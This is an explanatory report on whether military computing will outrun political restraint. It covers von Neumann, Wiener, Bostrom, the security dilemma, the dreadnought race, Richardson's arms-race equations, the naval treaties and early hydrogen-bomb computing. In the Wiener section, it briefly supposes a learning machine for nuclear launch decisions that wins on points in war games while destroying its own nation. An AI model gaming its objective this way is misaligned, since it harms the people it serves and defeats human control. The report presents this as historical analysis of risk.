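# Will military computing outpace political institutions and destroy the planet?

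## What the claim says and where it comes from

Military computing is the use of computers to design, aim and control weapons, to watch for attacks and to direct forces. It is as old as the electronic computer. The University of Pennsylvania built the first full-scale machine, the ENIAC, in the 1940s for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories to calculate artillery firing tables. Computers have since spread to missile guidance, early-warning systems, command posts and drones.

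One long-standing fear is that computing keeps making weapons faster, more accurate and farther-reaching, that political institutions adapt too slowly to contain them, and that destruction on a planetary scale is therefore likely. The mathematician John von Neumann set out most of this reasoning in *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in the business magazine *Fortune* in 1955. He had created a computer, the MANIAC, that played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb, and he was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

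The argument has four steps, and any of them could fail:

1. Computing keeps adding speed, accuracy and reach to weapons.
2. Rival states with no authority above them must adopt these gains or fall behind.
3. Those states agree on limits more slowly than the weapons change.
4. Once weapons reach the whole earth, a failure of restraint no longer stays local.

The growth of computing is the least disputed part of the claim. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a short talk from about the same time as the essay, von Neumann estimated that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a rate that compounds to roughly a thousandfold in a decade. Gregory Rawlins described the effect of such growth on weapons in *Moths to the Flame*, a popular book on computing from the 1990s. New weapons used to take ten to fifteen years to design, prototype and manufacture, but once software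 governs a weapon's performance, an improvement can take a year or less. According to his chapter *Evolution's Heavy Hand*, engineers upgraded the software of the American Patriot missile three times during the short Gulf War of 1991.

The pressure to keep up is harder to establish. In another chapter, *The Hyperkinetic War*, Rawlins described a sequence of moves: one side builds anti-aircraft missiles, the other builds missiles to destroy them, and then come jammers and decoys, smarter missiles that cut through the jamming, and robot planes. He concluded that all nations have "no choice" but to depend more and more on such weapons. But the sequence is only an illustration, and it cannot show that every state will keep competing. Rawlins also observed that precise weapons lower the value of tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield), because a commander who can destroy a mass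 of tanks with ordinary explosives has little reason to use a nuclear bomb on them. Greater accuracy can therefore raise or lower the danger, depending largely on the target.

### Von Neumann's essay

Von Neumann's central idea was that societies had absorbed the strains of new technology by operating over larger areas. Since the middle of the eighteenth century, he argued, industry had supplied more energy, better means of control and faster communication, and each improvement made the other two more effective. In his account, human reaction times and habits fix how long most affairs take, so people used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, and firms, armies and states grew to cover more ground. He called this growth a safety factor. It was limited by the size of the earth, and he believed that the world had reached that limit or come very close.

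The early signs appeared in war. By 1940, he wrote, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small as military units, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. Better aircraft and communications, and then nuclear weapons, made every country too small. He compared the nations of the near future to a country the size of Manhattan in a war fought with the weapons of 1900. People said during the First World War that the British admiral could lose the empire in an afternoon, but his fleet was at least fairly safe from technical surprise. With nuclear weapons, a minor invention might decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

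Von Neumann spent a good part of the essay arguing against a ban on dangerous inventions. He thought useful and dangerous techniques were too closely related to separate. Governments had tried to keep military science apart from open science, but had succeeded for only perhaps five years at a time. A ban would also reward whoever broke it, so it would need worldwide enforcement, and an authority strong enough to provide that could exist only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made the ban seem necessary. He thought, too, that a ban went against the ethos of industrial civilisation, which people still believed in after two world wars. He considered abolishing war a better aim, but doubted that the desire for it would last, because the revulsion against war after 1918 had given way in a serious crisis twenty years later. He concluded that the remaining option was "a long sequence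 of small, correct decisions".

Von Neumann did not forecast destruction, or even war. He wrote that the conditions he described would have led to war in any recent century, but he thought it presumptuous to say firmly whether they would do so by 1980 or soon after. He asked whether people could make the necessary adjustments fast enough. His most hopeful answer, in a passage the Institute for Advanced Study later reprinted, was that he thought the human species had an ability to come through such tests, "after varying amounts of trouble". The claim that destruction is likely is much stronger than his, and the essay does not support it.

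His rejection of bans is also narrower than it may seem. He opposed prohibiting technologies, by which he meant their invention and development. A treaty that caps the number of missiles two states deploy doesn't prohibit the underlying technology, and it looks much like one of his small decisions. He expected that the world would need new political forms and procedures. His forecasts had mixed success. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that deliberate intervention in the climate would probably arrive about as soon, on a scale hard to imagine, but neither has happened. He did warn his readers that most first guesses about the political effects of technology turn out wrong.

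### Machines that act before people can

Later computing undermined one of von Neumann's premises in the essay, that human reaction times set the pace of events. This holds only while people make the decisions. If a machine detects a threat, chooses a response and fires, events can move at the machine's pace, without the delay that human reactions used to impose. Von Neumann had seen part of this himself. In *Defense in Atomic War*, he said that having a counter to each of an enemy's fifty possible tricks would not be enough, because the defender would have to apply the counter almost at the instant the trick appeared.

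Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, worked out what this means for human control in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. He argued that machines may act so fast that people's power to correct them becomes worthless, much as a driver may hit a wall before he can react to seeing it. An off switch does not solve the problem, because control works by feedback and the operator has to learn what the machine is doing while there is still time to change it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who falls over because he cannot sense his body's position.

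Wiener then applied the point to nuclear war. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of training, and he thought it quite possible that someone would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machines would have to train on war games, because humanity would probably be extinct before there had been enough real nuclear wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the nation.

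Wiener did not estimate how likely this was, and the danger he described arises only if a government hands the decision to a machine or leaves its officers too little time to make it. Engineers say a system has a "human in the loop" when a machine may advise or prepare an action but a person must decide whether to take it. This restores some of the lost delay if the person has enough time and information to refuse.

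### Why rivals keep arming

The slowness of people and parliaments would matter less if some authority could hold rivals to an agreement. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, calls the present order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features. States cannot watch their own territory closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something gravely illegal. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely, with many people and governments pursuing their own advantage and a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely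 likely, unless the world leaves this condition.

Weapons of this kind belong mainly to states, so the lack of global governance matters more than the gaps in policing. Bostrom's closest example is the "safe first strike", in which whichever side attacks first escapes fairly unharmed. He imagined missile submarines that an enemy could easily track, and missile launches that were very hard to detect. Governments that did not want a war could then start one out of fear. Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He added that even if it were true, civilisation would not be doomed, because states might still build the missing institutions.

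Bostrom was also somewhat more favourable to bans than von Neumann. He thought a general halt to technology was hopeless, but that it was sensible to discourage particular lines of work, such as enriching uranium by laser, and to slow dangerous inventions relative to protective ones. The two men differ mostly over the value of delay. Von Neumann thought any barrier between useful and harmful research was futile because he expected it to break down within a decade, while Bostrom thought a few years might be long enough to develop a defence.

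In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of why peaceful states arm. A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make a rival less safe, so both arm even though neither wants war. The resulting build-up is an arms race if each side arms largely in response to the other. Jervis began with Rousseau's stag hunt. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. The table applies this to two states, A and B, and ranks the outcomes for each from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

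| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 4, B: 2 |
| A arms | A: 2, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |

Both states may arm even though each likes mutual restraint best. Say A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, and values mutual restraint at *u*₁, arming alone at *u*₂, mutual arming at *u*₃ and holding back alone at *u*₄, in descending order. A does better by holding back only if *p*(*u*₁ − *u*₂) is greater than (1 − *p*)(*u*₃ − *u*₄). With illustrative values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, A must think B more likely than not to hold back. If the worst outcome falls from 1 to −7, because a surprise attack could destroy a state that had not armed, A must be more than 90 per cent sure that B will hold back.

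Computing affects the dilemma through that last number. Jervis held that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly, and that a state which no surprise attack can destroy has "a margin of time and error" that lets it wait to see what its rival does. Faster and farther-reaching weapons shrink that margin. The dilemma is worse still if each state would rather be the only one armed than have both hold back. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by arming whatever the other does, unless the two expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely.

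Officials can also overlook the best outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared the results if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but did not mention the possibility that neither would. He favoured building.

Nuclear strategists found a partial solution in deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. President Kennedy's budget message of 1961, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quoted as one of the most authoritative statements of American policy, called for enough retaliatory forces to survive a first strike and still inflict unacceptable loss. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack is called a second-strike capability. Matching the enemy's arsenal does not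 provide it because, as Albert Wohlstetter explained in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), one old atomic bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many supersonic jets and ballistic missiles. *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, a later article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said that guaranteeing a second strike was neither automatic nor easy.

If both sides can survive an attack and retaliate, neither gains much by attacking first. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely believe the superpowers had reached this position by the mid-1960s, helped particularly by missile submarines that an attacker could not find. Hardened silos on land were less clearly helpful, because a number large enough to survive an attack might also be large enough to carry one out. Missile submarines were an advance in weaponry that made a first strike less tempting,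 so the argument cannot rest on every improvement in weapons being a step towards disaster.

### What "destroying the planet" means

"Destroying the planet" here means disaster for humanity, since nobody expects weapons to break up the earth itself. The possible outcomes differ enormously in scale, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. A global catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, currently more than 800 million people. In a collapse of civilisation, survivors across most of the world lose the governments, industry and trade that sustain them. The most severe outcome is human extinction. Bostrom sets his threshold for devastation near the lowest of these, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in global output of more than half for over a decade.

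Those who doubt the claim have considerable evidence. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki in 1945, although arsenals reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Deterrence gave leaders a reason for caution that their predecessors in 1914 lacked. Governments also learned. The United States kept nuclear bombers constantly in the air for only a short period, a practice that was expensive and raised the risk of an accident. Agreements helped too, as Bostrom grants, and in 2019 he could count only nine nuclear-armed states and no terrorist group believed ever to have had a bomb. Institutional adaptation includes any change in treaties, laws, organisations, procedures or norms that reduces the danger from a weapon, and much of it needs no grand settlement. On this view, institutions can lag behind weapons as long as they act before the worst happens, as they have so far.

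Some scholars think the years without nuclear war owe a good deal to luck. That record cannot settle the matter alone, because a sound system and a run of lucky escapes would both produce it. The histories of individual arms races are more informative. This report compares eight of them, from the battleships built before 1914 to the competition over advanced AI in 2026, by asking how soon limits followed the weapon, what nearly went wrong in the meantime, and what slowed or ended the race. It measures the delay as institutional lag, the time from a weapon's first deployment to the first binding limit on it that enters into force.

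## The battleship race and the naval treaties, 1906–1936

The earliest of the eight races began decades before the electronic computer, when only people could make the decisions. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship of 17,900 tons with ten 12-inch guns and a top speed of 21.6 knots. Germany was then building the *Deutschland* class, whose ships each carried four 11-inch guns and reached about 19 knots. *Dreadnought* made that design obsolete two years before German yards finished the last ship of the class in 1908.

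*Dreadnought* also devalued Britain's own fleet. British policy was to have a navy as large as the next two combined, but most of Britain's lead consisted of older battleships that now counted for much less, so a rival could begin building from a nearly equal position. Britain could not have protected its lead by holding back, because the United States and Japan were already planning ships with the same kind of armament.

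### The race with Germany

Germany had set out to challenge the Royal Navy before *Dreadnought* existed. Under the Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz planned a fleet with two-thirds as many capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers) as Britain's. Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) explains that Tirpitz meant this fleet to pressure Britain into treating Germany as an equal world power. Germany then added the new type of ship to its programme, with three large ships a year under the 1906 bill and four a year under the 1908 bill.

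The table shows how many dreadnought battleships each country launched each year, and Britain's total lead at the end of that year. The yearly figures come from History Learning Site, an educational website, and leave out battlecruisers.

| Year | Britain | Germany | Britain's lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1907 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1909 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
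| 1911 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1912 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1913 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 1914 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 29 | 17 | 12 |

In 1908 and 1909 Germany launched seven dreadnought battleships and Britain four, which left Britain only one ahead. That partly explains the "Navy Scare" of 1909, when the British suspected Germany of secretly speeding up its shipbuilding and many Germans feared a sudden British attack. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, the naval spending proposed in 1908 had already surprised and divided the Cabinet. But the government paid for the ships by raising new taxes in the "People's Budget", which caused a constitutional crisis. From 1910 to 1914 Britain launched another 21 dreadnought battleships and Germany ten.

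Attempts to limit naval building failed while the race was on. Britain wanted to discuss armaments at the second Hague Peace Conference in 1907, but Germany had refused beforehand to negotiate, and the delegates agreed only that governments should study the question. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British secretary of war, went to Berlin while Germany was considering another Navy Bill. Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war, while Britain wanted to keep its naval superiority at a lower cost. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance. Successive chancellors and most of Germany's civilian diplomats favoured a deal, but Tirpitz could block one, and in both countries shipbuilders, navy leagues and newspapers had made the fleet a matter of national pride.

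By then Germany had in effect lost. Its political system made new taxes hard to raise, and more and more critics wanted the money spent on the army, which mattered more against France and Russia. When war came, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers built or building. Germany had 26, or 58 per cent of the British total, which was short of Tirpitz's two-thirds target. Bönker judges that the race was decided almost as soon as it started, though German naval leaders would not admit it.

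The end of the naval race did little to make Europe safer. Bönker argues that naval rivalry did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but that defeat in it fed a panic among German leaders about losing Germany's place as a world power. He regards that panic as a necessary condition for the risks they took that July. Other historians put more weight on the armies. The naval race followed a technical breakthrough, but the build-up on land mostly did not. European armies had largely finished re-equipping with magazine rifles and quick-firing field guns before their spending surged, and newer weapons added little to the cost. If the build-up on land did more than the naval race to bring on the war, the most destructive arms race before 1945 owed little to new technology.

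### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who made important contributions to the mathematics of weather, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model describes two nations whose levels of arms, *x* and *y*, change over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which each nation adds arms. The positive coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each nation reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients *a* and *b*, also positive, measure fatigue and expense, which hold a nation back more as its own arsenal grows. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances and are negative when a nation is content.

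The arms settle at a fixed level if *ab* > *kl* and grow without limit if *ab* < *kl*. Suppose the first nation adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The second nation then adds arms until fatigue balances fear, which happens at *l*/*b* extra units. The first nation responds to each of those with *k*/*a* units, so the original unit leads to *kl*/*ab* more. Each further round multiplies the increase by the same factor, so the increases shrink if *kl*/*ab* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

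If *a* = *b* = 2, *k* = *l* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10, both rates of change are zero when each side has 10 units. If both start at 20, each changes by 20 − 40 + 10 = −10 units a year at first, and they fall back towards 10. If instead *k* = *l* = 2 and *a* = *b* = 1, two nations that start with 10 units each add arms at 20 − 10 + 10 = 20 units a year, and the rate keeps rising. They have about 44 units each after one year and 138 after two.

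This can happen even when the nations have no quarrel. If the second set of coefficients stays the same but *g* and *h* are both −10, so that each side is satisfied, the equations balance again at 10 units each, but the balance is unstable. If both nations start at 11, they arm without limit, and if both start at 9, they disarm. This is the security dilemma in another form. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame as aggressive intent is "really only defensiveness".

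Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He had first treated *x* as preparedness for war, but in *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson, 1938) he changed this to "threats minus co-operation", to allow for trade, travel and correspondence between the two groups. He assumed that the two alliances had equal coefficients and that co-operation stayed constant. Adding the two equations then gives a straight line when the yearly increase in total spending is plotted against total spending.

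The table gives the budgets in millions of pounds. The last column subtracts £194 million, the level at which Richardson's line implied no growth.

| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Excess over 194 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | 5.2 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 10.8 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 20.9 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 44.7 |
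| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 95.0 |

The excess roughly doubles every year. The slope of the line, about 0.73 a year, estimates *k* − *a*. Because it is positive, the system meets the condition for a runaway arms race. Richardson took £194 million to be the amount of arms spending that goodwill between the alliances could have offset, and the four powers were spending just over that in 1909. He was surprised by how closely the line fit. He placed the foreign politics of the time somewhere "between the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man", in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016).

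The fit is much weaker evidence than it looks. Five annual totals give only four yearly increases to plot, and a straight line can pass through any two points. The totals also don't show what each side did. From 1909 to 1911 France and Russia raised their spending by £12.5 million, while Germany's barely changed. German spending jumped only in 1913, from £68.2 million to £95.4 million. The totals leave out Britain, so the fit does not test the naval race with Germany.

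*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) notes that spending can grow exponentially because each side reacts to the other, because of pressure from arms industries at home, or because both sides are responding to a third country, and that the totals look the same in each case. Smith reports that most surveys of later work find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit them fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became openly nuclear powers.

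The equations also assume that nations react at once, although governments take years to order and build ships. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag to account for this. Richardson himself acknowledged a more basic limit, that his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". They show how a race can escalate out of control if nobody intervenes, but they do not predict whether anyone will do so.

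### Do arms races lead to war?

Richardson expected runaway arms races to end in war, but he found that historians mentioned an arms race in only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. Political scientists have since argued over the narrower question of whether a serious dispute is more likely to become a war if the two sides have been arming against each other.

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) studied 99 disputes between major powers. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 per cent) became wars, compared with 3 (4 per cent) of the other 71. To decide which disputes followed a race, Wallace estimated how fast each side's arms spending was growing and multiplied the two rates. The product can be high even when only one side is arming quickly. Growth of 30 per cent on one side and 3 per cent on the other gives about the same product as 9.5 per cent on both.

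The link almost disappeared when Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, re-analysed disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 using a different index and a different way of counting cases. Only 25 per cent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars were not preceded by one. Ten wars out of 13 would give that second figure, so reclassifying a few cases could change the result a good deal.

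Much of the argument concerned how to count the world wars. Splitting the First World War into pairs of opponents counts one breakdown of peace many times, and most of those pairs had been arming. Counting the war once removes much of the evidence for a link between arming and war. Neither method is obviously right, because the pairs are not independent and a single entry gives a war among all the great powers the same weight as a war between two.

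Later studies have mostly supported a link, though a weaker one than Wallace's figures suggest. Susan Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, reran the tests with rival measures of an arms race, including Diehl's, and with different sets of disputes. The relationship was positive and statistically significant each time, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that a correlation could be direct, indirect or spurious. Two states that expect to fight will arm, and they are also more likely to fight, even if the arms themselves have no effect.

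Another problem is that all these studies started from disputes, so they left out any arms race that deterred a dispute from breaking out. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, instead looked for arms races among long-standing rivals, whether or not a dispute followed. They still found that races made both disputes and wars more likely.

Arms races seem to be a warning sign of war, and perhaps a modest cause of it. This conclusion is harder to apply to computing, because most of the evidence predates nuclear weapons, which some later findings suggest may weaken the link between arms races and war. The kind of race may matter too. Samuel Huntington, in a 1958 analysis reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *End of the Arms Race* (1987), argued that races in numbers are more likely to end in war than races in new technology, because each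 new weapon gives the side that is behind a fresh start. *Dreadnought* did this for Germany. If Huntington was right, rapid technical change does not by itself make a race more likely to end in war, although it may make any war that follows far worse.

### The Washington treaty and its successors

The war removed the German fleet from the competition, and a new one soon opened between the United States, Britain and Japan. This time governments stopped it. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, built or building, if the other naval powers made comparable cuts. Five countries signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships as follows:

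| Country | Tons | Share of the British limit |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Writers usually give the ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, which slightly overstates the French and Italian shares. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and a navy could replace its ships only after 20 years' service. Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the treaty also restricted new bases and fortifications in the western Pacific, which made it hard for the American and British fleets to fight near Japan. Navies did scrap ships under the treaty. In 1924 the US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington*, launched in September 1921, as a target.

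The institutional lag was almost 17 years, from *Dreadnought*'s entry into service to 17 August 1923, when the Washington treaty took effect, and that period included a world war. Drafting the limits accounted for little of the delay, since diplomats at Washington agreed terms in less than three months once the main governments wanted to save money.

Battleships also suited a treaty because countries could verify each other's compliance without foreign inspectors. A battleship took years to build, occupied one of a few large yards and could not easily be hidden once afloat, so naval attachés and the press could count them. Later nuclear treaties had to deal with warheads inside missiles, which observers cannot count this way. A ship's weight was harder to check than the number of ships, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers heavier than they declared.

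The main gap in the Washington treaty was cruisers. It capped each one at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so navies began building many at the maximum size. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to close the gap. France and Italy stayed away, and Britain, which wanted many smaller cruisers to protect its trade routes, could not agree with the United States, which wanted fewer and larger ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 finally limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan. Rivalry had moved to the ships the first treaty left open, but the three largest navies brought most of it under control only about seven years after the Washington limits began.

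The treaties ended because Japan no longer wanted them. Its navy had split over the limits, and officers who resented a permanent 60 per cent share gained influence after 1930, while the army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 set Japan against the other signatories. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and in January 1936 it withdrew from a new conference in London after the others refused it parity. That March, Britain, France and the United States signed a second London treaty, which kept limits on the size of ships but dropped the ratios. The Washington limits expired on 31 December 1936. Within a year Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

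## Computers and the hydrogen bomb, 1945–1963

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945. By the end of 1955, both it and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs at least a hundred times as powerful. American scientists used electronic computers to help design theirs, which makes this the first of the eight races to involve military computing.

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses a fission bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse. Enrico Fermi suggested the idea to his fellow physicist Edward Teller in 1941, and Teller spent most of the next decade on a version called the Super, in which a fission bomb would ignite a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is plentiful, and in principle more fuel would always give a bigger explosion. The designers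 planned to add some tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that ignites at a lower temperature.

### Why hand calculation could not settle the design

Carson Mark led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists had designed the atomic bomb. In *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950*, Mark (1974) explained that it was hard to predict whether a hydrogen bomb would work because the burning fuel would gain and lose energy at comparable rates. If the fuel had gained ten times as much energy as it lost, a rough estimate would have shown that the bomb would work. Because the two rates were nearly equal, a small error in estimating either could reverse the answer.

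The gains and losses also depended on each other. Hotter fuel burns faster, but it also expands, which slows the burning, and it radiates heat away. In early 1944 Teller told his colleagues that he had overlooked a large loss, the inverse Compton effect, in which fast electrons in the fuel lose energy by colliding with particles of light. Mark's division eventually concluded that only a numerical calculation that followed all the important processes at once could settle the matter.

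Experiments were little help in designing the hydrogen bomb. The designers of fission bombs could measure critical masses and study implosions without setting off a nuclear explosion, but there was no comparable test for thermonuclear fuel. Physicists needed a detailed calculation of a fission explosion just to find the conditions at the start of thermonuclear burning. They spent more than two years preparing the calculation and ran it in 1950 on a computer that IBM kept on public display on Madison Avenue in New York.

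The word "computer" still often meant a person with a desk calculator. Von Neumann once estimated that 100 such people would need four years to do the calculations for the Super, according to Fitzpatrick in *Teller's Technical Nemeses*. In 1949 he expected the electronic machine he was building at Princeton to do them in 24 to 30 hours.

### The Los Alamos problem on ENIAC

The first full program run on ENIAC was a calculation for the Super. The war had ended before the Army could use the machine for firing tables, and von Neumann arranged for Los Alamos to have it first. According to *December 1945*, a short history from the American Physical Society, the service log lists the first run on 10 December 1945. The women who helped load the problem did not know what it was for.

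According to the fullest account, the historian Anne Fitzpatrick's *Igniting The Light Elements* (1998), the work took about six weeks. ENIAC could hold only twenty ten-digit numbers and could not store a program, so the staff entered thousands of steps through switches and plugboards and supplied the data on a million punched cards.

Nicholas Metropolis, Stanley Frankel and Anthony Turkevich, who ran the problem, wanted to know whether a mixture of deuterium and tritium would keep burning and ignite pure deuterium, and how much tritium that would take. They solved three partial differential equations for various starting temperatures and amounts of tritium. To fit the equations into the machine, they let conditions vary in only one dimension and left out several effects, including the inverse Compton loss that Teller had reported almost two years earlier. They also ignored the escape of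 fast neutrons through the sides, which Teller later called the gravest simplification. They did not attempt the second half of the problem, whether the burning would spread through the deuterium once it started. Their report described the work largely as an exercise and a test of the computer.

Teller was more confident. In April 1946 he held a secret conference at Los Alamos to review the results. The 31 people there included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviet Union. The conference report, whose conclusion Teller mostly wrote, described the bomb as likely to succeed and estimated that it needed less than 400 grams of tritium, although only a minority of the ENIAC runs supported that figure. Robert Serber, another physicist at the conference, did not find the conclusion credible. He and Teller agreed on more cautious wording, but it did not appear in the final version.

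### The Baruch Plan

While Los Alamos was studying the Super, American officials were trying to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any such plant run by a nation would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the control system was working.

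Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, and work out controls later. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The American plan failed because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

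Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Gromyko's plan would have had the United States destroy its bombs with no means of checking that nobody else was building any. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Each government feared the outcome in Jervis's table in which it held back while the other armed. The two governments also may not have been ready for a deal. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the United States tested two of its own at Bikini Atoll during the negotiations.

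Governments had detailed proposals within a year of Hiroshima, when only the United States had the weapon and it had perhaps ten bombs, so slowness does not explain this failure.

### The decision to build the Super

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. Teller and his allies called for a crash programme to build the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war.

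The committee met at the end of October, and all eight members present advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, so their objections were not mainly technical. Six of them wrote that it could become "a weapon of genocide", because its power had no limit and it would mostly kill civilians. They believed that American atomic bombs could deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, in a separate statement, proposed asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They argued that this could work without inspectors, because existing instruments would probably detect a test.

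The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have such a bomb if the United States did not. On 31 January 1950 Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defense for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build it, and announced that the work would go ahead.

At that moment nobody had a workable design. The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett had grown tired of waiting for computers, and in December they had begun a simplified calculation with slide rules and desk calculators. They used the Monte Carlo method, which Ulam and von Neumann had developed. It follows particles one at a time, using random numbers to determine what happens to each, and counts the outcomes, much as one could estimate the odds of winning at solitaire by playing many hands.

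Ulam and Everett were about halfway through their calculations when Truman made his announcement. Before the end of February they found that the amount of tritium they had assumed was not nearly enough. By June the physicist Hans Bethe thought the bomb would probably need a kilogram. Reactors make tritium with neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium, and a plutonium atom is about 80 times as heavy. Making a kilogram of tritium would therefore have meant giving up roughly 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about a dozen Nagasaki-type bombs. New calculations on ENIAC that summer gave similar results. Fermi and Ulam then worked out, again by hand, that the deuterium would probably stop burning even if it ignited.

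### From a new design to a test

The solution began in January 1951, when Ulam proposed using a fission bomb to compress the thermonuclear fuel strongly before it burned. Teller then saw that radiation from the fission bomb could do the compressing. The details remain classified, according to *The spark of the Super* (Chadwick, 2026). The United States tested the design in November 1952, only 20 months after Ulam and Teller wrote it up.

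Computers were most useful in those months. The new design was hard to calculate but easier than the Super, and several machines were becoming available. A group at Princeton under the physicist John Wheeler used SEAC, a government computer in Washington, to calculate how the fuel would burn. In September 1952 Wheeler reported that it would probably burn very well. MANIAC, which Metropolis had built at Los Alamos to von Neumann's Princeton design, began running that spring and calculated the compression. Unlike ENIAC, it could store a program, and it weighed half a ton, according to the Nuclear Museum.

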